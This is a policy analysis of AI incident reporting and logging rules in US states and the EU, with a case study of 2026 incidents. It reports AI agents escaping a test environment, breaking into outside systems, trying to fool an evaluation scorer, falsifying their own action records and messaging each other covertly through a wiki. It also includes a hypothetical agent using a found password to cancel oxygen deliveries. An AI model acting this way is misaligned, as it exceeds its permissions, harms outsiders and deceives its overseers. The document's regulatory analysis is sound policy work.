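A reckless developer might not file a notice, but an authority could detect unreported large training runs by comparing notices with suppliers' records, much as Michigan's researchers compared employers' reports with hospital files. These runs need thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and often sit in rented data centres. The comparison would not catch a small model that is dangerous because of what its developer trained it to do, but a compute threshold would miss that model anyway.

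A confidential notice of this kind would take a large laboratory a few hours a quarter, and an authority investigating an attack would know whom to call. But outsiders could not check whether the authority used it, as with the stapler reports that the FDA kept out of public view. Publishing totals would help only a little, because with 15 companies on the list even a total could reveal a competitor's plans. Letting a legislative committee or an independent auditor inspect the notices in private would be a better safeguard.

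## Incident reporting: triggers, deadlines, contents and recipients

Authorities can learn from a notice that an exempt developer exists, and from an incident report that the exemption may have been a mistake. A reporting duty must specify what triggers a report, how soon it is due, what it contains and who receives it. Lawmakers have so far designed these rules for high-risk systems and the largest models, and almost none apply to exempt developers.

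### What triggers a report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
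- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Everything on the list except deception requires actual harm. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights but haven't yet hurt anyone with them, the developer doesn't have to report the theft. If a model broke into a hospital's computers and caused $20 million of damage without injuring anyone, the developer probably wouldn't have to report that either, because catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, developers therefore have to report an incident before harm occurs only if the deception clause applies.

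The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, would go further and count any loss of control and any unauthorised access to weights as incidents, whether or not anyone is hurt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the earlier discussion draft also did not require harm, but it left out deception. The July bill restores deception and drops the draft's $50 million revenue floor. However, it lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so officials could exempt more developers from the duty but not add any.

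The EU's trigger requires harm, but much less of it. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

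Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for consultation in September 2025, harm to one patient is enough to trigger a report, even if the AI system causes it indirectly. The draft gives the example of software that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. But it would limit reports about fundamental rights to large-scale, significant interference, and it excludes harm that results from users' unexpected misuse.

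### The circularity problem

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the break-in under the state definition. Nobody was injured, so only the deception clause could apply, and every part of that clause must be satisfied.

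Whether the agents deceived OpenAI depends on whether they tried to hide their actions or simply used every means available. The test was probably not "designed to elicit" the behaviour, since it was meant to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. It is harder to say whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the damage was limited and this break-in was far from causing mass casualties.

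An outsider would need the agents' logs, their instructions and details of the test environment to answer these questions. A report is supposed to supply this information, but the developer must answer the questions first to know whether a report is due. The problem is worse because the report must also explain why the incident qualifies. New York and Illinois require only a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, but that belief must cover every part of the definition.

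The EU's exemptions are similarly circular. A provider that has judged its hiring tool not to be high-risk has no duty under Article 73 to report that the tool has been rejecting women, although that report would be the best evidence that the provider misjudged the tool.

Arnold and Llerena would let deception or loss of control trigger a report but would not require either. For an exempt developer, the better trigger is an event that someone can observe without judging the model's intentions, such as a person going to hospital, the weights leaving the company's control, or the system entering a computer that its operator had no permission to use. US workplace safety rules similarly treat a lost fingertip, but not a chipped tooth, as a reportable injury.

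### Deadlines

The table compares the rules. It leaves out fines, which in the three states fall only on large developers.

| Rule | Must harm occur? | Deadline | Recipient | Smaller and open-source developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
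| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Covered only above 10^26; academic research exempt |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Covered only above 10^26 |
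| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Commerce Department | Covered only above 10^26 |
| EU Article 73 | Yes | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | National market surveillance authorities | Covered if the system is high-risk |
| EU Article 55 | Usually | "Without undue delay"; code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Covered only if the model poses systemic risk |

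The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose engineers find strong evidence of an incident on 1 May and confirm it on 20 May. In New York the report is due on 4 May. In California the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 May and has until 4 June.

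Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers models with systemic risk, gives no number of days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply, fills the gap. Signatories have:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
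- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Article 73 is more precise because the Act itself sets its deadlines. But the duty has little practical effect before December 2027, because no system for a sensitive use legally counts as high-risk until then.

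### What a report contains

The forms in the three states have four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, so two accurate sentences could be enough to comply.

Arnold and Llerena list details of the Hugging Face break-in that these fields would have missed, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and how quickly it warned the victim. They recommend giving authorities the power to demand such details after a serious event, since nobody can list them all in advance.

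In the EU, a provider of a high-risk system may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline, but it must also investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This last duty takes little effort and would suit an exempt developer, because a routine software update can destroy the evidence.

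Developers of open-weight models may know nothing about a copy that a stranger has modified. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final reporting section omits that sentence. It would be worth including in any reporting duty that covers open releases, because developers who fear they must explain everything may prefer not to learn about incidents.

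### Who receives it

California sends reports to its emergency services office, whose online portal accepts confidential submissions from developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York is creating an office within its financial regulator, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to pay its running costs, so its budget does not depend entirely on the legislature's interest in AI. Illinois sends each report to two bodies, according to the Illinois General Assembly text.

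All three states keep the reports out of public records but require yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The states may also pass individual reports to other parts of government. Each state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, which reduces the problem of duplicate filing.

The United States has no federal rule on AI incident reporting yet. Axios reported in September 2026 that the White House's new framework for advanced models had no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly, and that Congress had passed no law on the subject.

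In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system normally reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and inform the Commission immediately. Since the 2026 amendments, some providers report directly to the AI Office instead.

### One incident at an exempt company

Suppose a company with twelve employees trains a language model with 4 × 10^24 operations and releases the weights. It also sells online agents, built on the model, that manage delivery schedules for medical suppliers in the United States and France. At 9:00 on Monday 6 March 2028, an engineer learns that over the weekend one of these agents used a password it found in an old email to enter a rival oxygen supplier's computers and cancel 60 deliveries. A customer had told the agent to clear a backlog. A patient in Lyon is now in hospital with serious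 breathing problems. The supplier has restored the other deliveries, so nobody else is in danger.

The company does not have to report under any of the AI rules. The last column shows when it would have to report if the rule covered it.

| Rule | Why this company need not report | Deadline for a covered developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Model below 10^26 operations | Tuesday 21 March, if this was a loss of control |
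| New York and Illinois | Model below 10^26 operations | Thursday 9 March, 9:00, if this was a loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Model below 10^26 operations | Thursday 9 March, 9:00, if this was a loss of control, even with no injury |
| EU Article 55 and code | Model below 10^25 operations | Saturday 11 March, if this was a serious cybersecurity breach |
| EU Article 73 | Scheduling software is not high-risk | Tuesday 21 March; Thursday 16 March had the patient died |

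Even the covered developer would have to decide whether an agent was out of control if it pursued its customer's goal by forbidden means, because neither the state laws nor the bill defines the term.

The oxygen supplier may have to report a breach of patients' data under EU data protection law, normally within 72 hours. But it would report an intruder, possibly without knowing that the intruder was an AI agent. The only firm that knows this has no duty to tell anyone. Other companies may meanwhile be running agents that use the same downloaded weights and are equally likely to use passwords they find.

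Under a residual duty triggered by a hospital admission or an unauthorised entry, the company would send the authority a few lines by Thursday giving the product, the time, what happened, who was affected and whom to call. If this took an hour, it would cost about €40, based on the Commission's estimate of wages.

### Reporting rules in twenty other jurisdictions

Most other governments have not closed this gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer, including the EU, India, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom. It breaks a reporting duty into a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. It identifies 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, only three of which state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of the three are in EU law, and the third governs the use of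 generative AI in Brazil's courts.

Eight jurisdictions had no incident reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had only the EU's rules. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force required AI model providers to report serious incidents. In most places with reporting rules, the rules applied to other organisations, such as banks, public bodies or online platforms.

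The study also found no binding duty anywhere to report a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The EU's code of practice defines near misses but lets the provider judge whether one matters enough to report. Under South Korea's voluntary guidelines, financial firms should report as soon as there might be an AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk. That is a lower threshold for reporting, but firms face no consequences for ignoring it.

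Every rule requires one organisation to report on its own model or service, and no authority is responsible for combining the reports. This gap matters most for exempt systems. If 50 small firms build on the same open-weight model and each sees one minor failure, none of them has anything serious to report, even though the failures together reveal a fault in the model.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that only the EU and California had AI-specific reporting rules as of May 2026, leaving most AI use worldwide uncovered. This is slightly overstated, as the Brazilian court rule shows, but the exceptions are narrow.

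### Alternative designs

Reporting near misses would warn authorities before anyone is hurt, but it would be expensive if the term covered every odd output. A short list of reportable near misses would serve exempt developers better. Theft of model weights and unauthorised entry into someone else's computers are serious enough to report even if no damage follows. The theft would not be reportable if the developer had already published the weights.

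Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test, that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This includes unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. They recommend that an agency refine the list by regulation, since a behaviour stops being surprising once everyone understands it. The test would clearly have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It suits a large laboratory with staff who study its models, but it would be a poor residual duty, because a volunteer can't tell what would surprise a regulator and a firm that had never tested its model wouldn't know what to expect from it.

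A short notice followed by details on request would help small firms more. The notice would contain only facts the developer already has, and the authority would ask for more about the few incidents that need it. Arnold and Llerena suggest this for cases where a full report would distract a company from stopping the harm. For an exempt developer, it also solves the circularity problem, because the authority decides what the incident means rather than the developer.

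Periodic reports work best for events that are individually minor. Large frontier developers must already send California summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and New York and Illinois will require the same from 2027. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argues that a regular schedule saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release (cited in Arnold and Llerena). An exempt firm could send an annual count of minor failures by type, which would let an authority spot a fault shared by many products. The count would come too late to help during an attack, so it could only supplement the short notice.

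Confidentiality makes companies more willing to write things down. India's national guidelines propose an AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty, and the study of twenty jurisdictions found no other country that had deliberately made this choice. But secrecy can also do harm, as the FDA's hidden stapler reports showed. A workable compromise is to keep the details private, publish counts by type of product and let the authority warn companies that may be vulnerable.

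Lawmakers could test their chosen trigger on past incidents before enacting it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs wider attention and notes that nobody had previously evaluated whether such criteria work reliably on real cases.

### Objections

According to the Commission's draft guidance, the reporting duty is limited to serious incidents because authorities could otherwise be overwhelmed by trivial reports. The guidance's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications and temporary downtime. If every error were reportable, an online service that handles a million requests a day and gets one in a thousand wrong would have to file 1,000 reports a day. This is a good reason not to require reports of malfunctions, but it does not apply to hospital admissions and break-ins.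 US data breach laws also support a short list of triggers, since those without an exception for minor breaches performed worst.

Companies also reasonably fear that a report will be used against them. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue large developers, and exempting reports from public records does not stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own files. Requiring companies to explain why an incident "qualifies" adds to the risk, since the answer reads like an admission of fault. Lawmakers could drop that field and, as US workplace rules do, state that a report is not an admission of fault. A mandatory duty also helps honest firms because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, the companies that disclose most under a voluntary system attract the most scrutiny.

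A duty to report only known failures also gives exempt companies a reason not to look for them. Arnold and Llerena raise this problem about risk assessments, which companies may skip or weaken if the results trigger a report, and recommend minimum requirements for the assessments. Such requirements would be too burdensome for a small exempt developer. A lighter option is to require a public contact address and start the reporting deadline when a credible complaint arrives there, which would at least prevent companies from ignoring what customers and victims tell them.

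Finally, the receiving office may be unable to act on reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They propose sharing reports with legislators, federal agencies and allied governments, and bringing in outside auditors where officials lack expertise. New York's levy on large developers addresses funding and could also cover the review of small firms' reports, but it does not guarantee that the state can hire people who understand them.

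## Unreleased models: the 2026 break-ins as a test of the research exemption

The EU's research exemption rests on the assumption that an unreleased model can't do much harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's computers. Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had a legal duty to tell anyone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

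The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' full ability, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. It had also tried to cut the test environment off from the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the internal model "pre-release", but a week later it added that the model was a prototype it had never intended to release. This matters because most duties under EU law begin at release.

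| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent reaching the internet and exchanging messages with other agents, which the company had tried to prevent |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI deals with an outage that agents caused, closes some of the gaps and restarts its hacking tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and obtain credentials and limited private data |
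| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover the agents' activity and start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had informed law enforcement and found no tampering with the public models on its platform. The company knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was. Only OpenAI could tell it, and OpenAI took a week after the attack to work that out. The people who handled the July outage had not understood the significance of what their colleagues saw in May.

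OpenAI then invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at the company for METR. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but took part anyway.

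The investigators also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained some small-scale falsification. OpenAI limited the investigation to dates that excluded the earlier episodes in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the report. But Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

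### Other incidents

OpenAI's agents had already acted on outside websites that spring. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by the agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had used the site for two months to pass messages to one another. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed them the next day. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

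A week later, other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

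Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI's July disclosure and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One of the three models involved was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release.

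CyberScoop reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. It also reported that when the models found signs that their targets were real, Opus 4.7 continued the attack, Mythos 5 reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, and the internal model, the newest, stopped.

On 18 September, Google disclosed a similar case. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

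### Applying the state laws

Only California's law was in force at the time. Because nobody was hurt, only its clause on deception could cover the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena analysed that clause in July, before METR's investigators published their evidence.

In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to conceal anything. Wijk and colleagues later found falsified records, which make it much easier to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against their developer.

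The deception must also have served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and it is less certain that it did. The agents escaped by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception, and they falsified records mainly to mislead the program that scored the test. That program is arguably not a safety control, although anyone monitoring the agents would have relied on the same records.

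The exception for evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour probably does not help OpenAI. The hardest element to establish is then a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if they could contribute to harm on the scale that the law counts as catastrophic. Arnold and Llerena point out that greater hacking ability raises the stakes of what an agent might do, but so do most other improvements in AI. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" would help a regulator argue that the risk did materially increase.

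The attack therefore probably did not have to be reported, though the case for reporting is stronger than it looked in July. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also conclude in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that it likely fell below the states' thresholds. The reporting deadline makes the test even less workable. If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August, but METR's investigators first arrived on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August.

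The other incidents are easier to classify. Anthropic's models did not have to subvert any controls to reach the internet, because the connection was already open. Google's model apparently treated its targets as part of the test. No public information about the wiki or RubyGems incidents suggests a risk of mass casualties. California law probably did not require reports of any of these incidents.

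### Does Article 2(8) remove the EU duty to report?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A company can contest that duty by arguing that Article 2(8) exempts its testing, that the model was never on the market, or that the incident was not serious enough. Any one of these arguments, if accepted, would be enough.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written by Anselm Küsters for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concludes that the most consequential AI security incident so far probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, and Article 55 covers only models that a provider has placed on the market. Küsters sees the gap as structural, since companies run their most demanding tests before release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,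 2026) reports that some lawyers took a similar view in October.

One of three replies is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI therefore had to secure the model and report serious incidents involving it. This is the best argument for a duty to report the attack, because Article 2(8) covers only work done before a model's release. OpenAI could answer that it had removed Sol's usual safeguards for the test, or that the internal model did most of the damage. But Article 55 does not require that a customer be using the model when an incident happens.

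Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. The argument works only by luck, because it relies on Sol's release, which would have been irrelevant if the internal model had acted alone.

The Commission has suggested a broader reply, that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. It told MLex (2026) that it would assess incidents case by case. It also told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

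The Act gives this reading some support. A recital says that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A break-in that exposes personal data might affect people's rights and so fall outside this exception. But the same recital says that providers' obligations begin when a model is placed on the market, and testing a prototype does not seem to supply it to anyone. The lifecycle argument is more convincing for a model that the company later releases than for one it never meant to release.

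The third reply is that an agent attacking real systems is no longer in a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Article 2(8) does exclude testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and nobody plans an escape as a trial. Even if Uuk is right that the exemption ends when the agent escapes, the escape does not place the model on the market, so a company could still dispute the duty under Article 55.

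Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, has not endorsed either side's reading. He told MLex that the Commission's case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption turns out to be as broad as some lawyers think, he would update the Act, because he thinks the risk appears when the technology exists, not when the public can use it.

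The requirement that an incident be serious is a problem even for released models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody stole anything from the wiki or demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the deadlines in the code of practice clearly applied. The attack on Hugging Face fits the code better, since it has a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

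Under the current text, OpenAI probably had to report the Hugging Face attack because Sol was involved. A company whose never-released model attacked someone would have a good argument that it did not have to report the attack, and only a court can settle this.

### What regulators have done so far

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it is less clear whether it reported the wiki episode. On 7 September, The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it had arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the episode. Since the reports are confidential, outsiders can't check which account is right.

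There is no such conflict over RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv treats a report as compulsory but acknowledges that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require one. It suggests OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly.

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, Foo Yun Chee reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

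*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A case on that basis would not depend on whether each incident was serious enough to report, but the Commission would still have to show that the research exemption does not protect the companies.

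### Three ways to close the gap

The quickest remedy is official guidance. Lagodinsky wants the Commission to explain its reading of the exemption as soon as possible, and Küsters suggests using the code of practice or guidance on Article 55 to clarify how to report incidents from pre-release tests. Neither step would require legislation, but guidance can't add a duty that the Act does not contain, and the code binds only the companies that sign it.

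Guidance could also burden researchers more than it appears to. If the Commission declared that internal use generally counts as placing a model on the market, every other duty on general-purpose models would apply along with the reporting duty. A university laboratory could then have to publish a summary of the training content for every prototype, even though nobody outside the laboratory would ever use it. Limiting this reading to models trained with more than 10^25 operations would spare most laboratories, but it would miss a smaller model trained to hack.

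Lawmakers could instead amend Article 2(8), for example by ending the exemption for the largest models when training begins. This would give companies more certainty than guidance would, but it would take longer. The Commission proposed the last set of amendments in November 2025, and they took effect in July 2026. Deleting Article 2(8) altogether would be excessive, because it would apply product rules to experiments. It might also fail to cover unreleased models unless lawmakers changed the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used only for research before release.

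The third option is to keep the exemption but add one duty that depends on what a model does to outsiders. If a model under development enters someone else's computers without permission, its developer would have to tell the authority and the victim, whether or not the developer planned to release the model. This would also need legislation, but a much narrower change. There is a precedent in aviation, where, as Küsters notes, independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

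Arnold and Llerena also want reporting laws to focus on models that the public cannot use rather than on deployment. Covino and colleagues propose a common standard for companies to report incidents and the risks of their internal models. The standard would give a government earlier warning but require regular assessments of each model, so it suits large laboratories better than exempt ones.

The new duty's coverage depends on its exact trigger, so the table tests the current rules and two versions of the duty on the known incidents. The wider version would cover any contact with an outside system that the developer had not approved, even if the model did not break into anything.

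| Incident | California law | Article 55 as written | Entry without permission | Any unapproved contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not | Probably, because of GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Very unlikely | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Google: three companies | Very unlikely | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| RubyGems | Very unlikely | Unclear | Disputed | Yes |
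| German wiki | Very unlikely | Unclear | Doubtful | Yes |

The narrow trigger covers the clear break-ins but may miss RubyGems and the wiki. The wide one covers all of them but could also cover trivial events, since a research agent that browses the web may visit thousands of sites a day, and its developer won't have approved each one. A workable compromise would be to require a report if a model enters an outside system without permission, or if it reaches the internet from an environment that its developer meant to keep offline. The developer should report each episode once, however many agents took part, because otherwise the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could have led to 700 reports.

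### The cost to ordinary research

Anthropic's review gives a rough idea of how often such a duty would apply. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 test runs, or one incident per 47,000 runs (Willison, 2026). At that rate, a university laboratory that ran 500 hacking tests a year would file about one report every 94 years. If each report took an hour, Anthropic's three would have cost about €120 at the Commission's rate of €40 an hour. The true rate may be higher, since a review can miss incidents, but most research involves no hacking tests and should produce even fewer reports.

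Finding the incidents costs far more than reporting them. Anthropic had to review all 141,006 runs to find six. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, for an investigation based mainly on about 1,300 records and the agents' messages. A small laboratory could not afford such an investigation, at roughly $300 per record. The duty should therefore cover only incidents that the developer knows about or that an outsider credibly reports to it. A large company that runs hacking tests could reasonably be required to search its records too, because it creates more of the risk and already has the tools.

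A heavier regime could also discourage useful tests. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes the company's explanation that it tests models before release because it doesn't yet know what they can do. If every test brought legal duties, some developers would run fewer tests and know less about their models. A duty that applies only when a test has effects outside the test environment adds no burden to tests that stay contained, and it gives developers a reason to improve containment, which failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

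But heavy fines for the incident itself could discourage companies from looking for others. Anthropic found its three incidents because it chose to look, and two of the victims would probably not have found out otherwise. Lawmakers should penalize exempt developers only for concealing an incident.

An effects-based duty can't prevent the first accident, but it might have prompted questions before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, and the RubyGems incident was in May. An OpenAI team also saw an agent reach the internet in May when it should have been offline. That observation alone would have required a report under the compromise trigger, about six weeks before the attack. The authority could then have asked OpenAI how it had fixed the problem before it restarted its tests.

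## Logs and cooperation with investigators

Nobody can check an incident report without evidence. METR's investigators could reconstruct much of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept records of its agents' activity and agreed to share them. AI laws don't require exempt developers to keep such records, and they give authorities only limited power to demand the ones that exist.

### What a log can contain

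An AI agent works in steps. At each step, software sends the model some text, the model replies, and the software may act on the reply by running a command or searching a database (a "tool call"). A log of this work can include:

- the version of the model, its settings and the safeguards in use;
- the company running the agent and the customer who set the task;
- the prompts and any documents the agent read;
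- the model's replies, including any written reasoning;
- each tool call, with its time, target, account and result.

The settings can change how investigators understand an incident. Cameron points out in *The five-day gap* that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking for the test, so its models did not defeat them. An outsider with only the list of commands could not have known this.

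*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed logs of this kind are inadequate for high-risk uses, because many failures arise from how people and software divide the work. A log might contain a hiring tool's recommendation but not whether the recruiter read the application before accepting the recommendation. This is a fair criticism of the rules for high-risk systems, but requiring these extra records from exempt developers would be too much, since somebody would have to record the staff's actions as well as the software's.

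### The AI Act's logging rules

The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* states that these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works after release. Providers mostly choose what to record, except in systems for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must at least record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified it.

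Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. These duties start with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. They don't apply to a provider that has judged its hiring tool not to be high-risk, so it can delete its logs every night.

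### Three possible duties for exempt developers

Lawmakers could require exempt developers to log everything their systems do (full logging) or only what their agents do to computers outside the company (outside-action logging). The lightest option is a preservation duty, which would require a developer that learns of a serious incident to keep whatever records it has.

Suppose a small company's agents carry out 2,000 tasks a day, each with 50 steps, and each step adds 20 kilobytes of text. Suppose also that storage costs €0.02 per gigabyte per month and staff time costs €40 an hour, the Commission's rate.

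Full logging produces one megabyte per task and two gigabytes a day. Over six months (183 days), that comes to 366 gigabytes, which costs about €88 a year to store. If staff also spend 40 hours a year controlling access, deleting old entries and answering customers who ask what data the company holds about them, that adds €1,600 a year.

If five of the 50 steps involve an outside system and each needs a two-kilobyte record, six months of outside-action logs take up less than four gigabytes and cost under €1 a year to store. Ten hours of staff time add €400.

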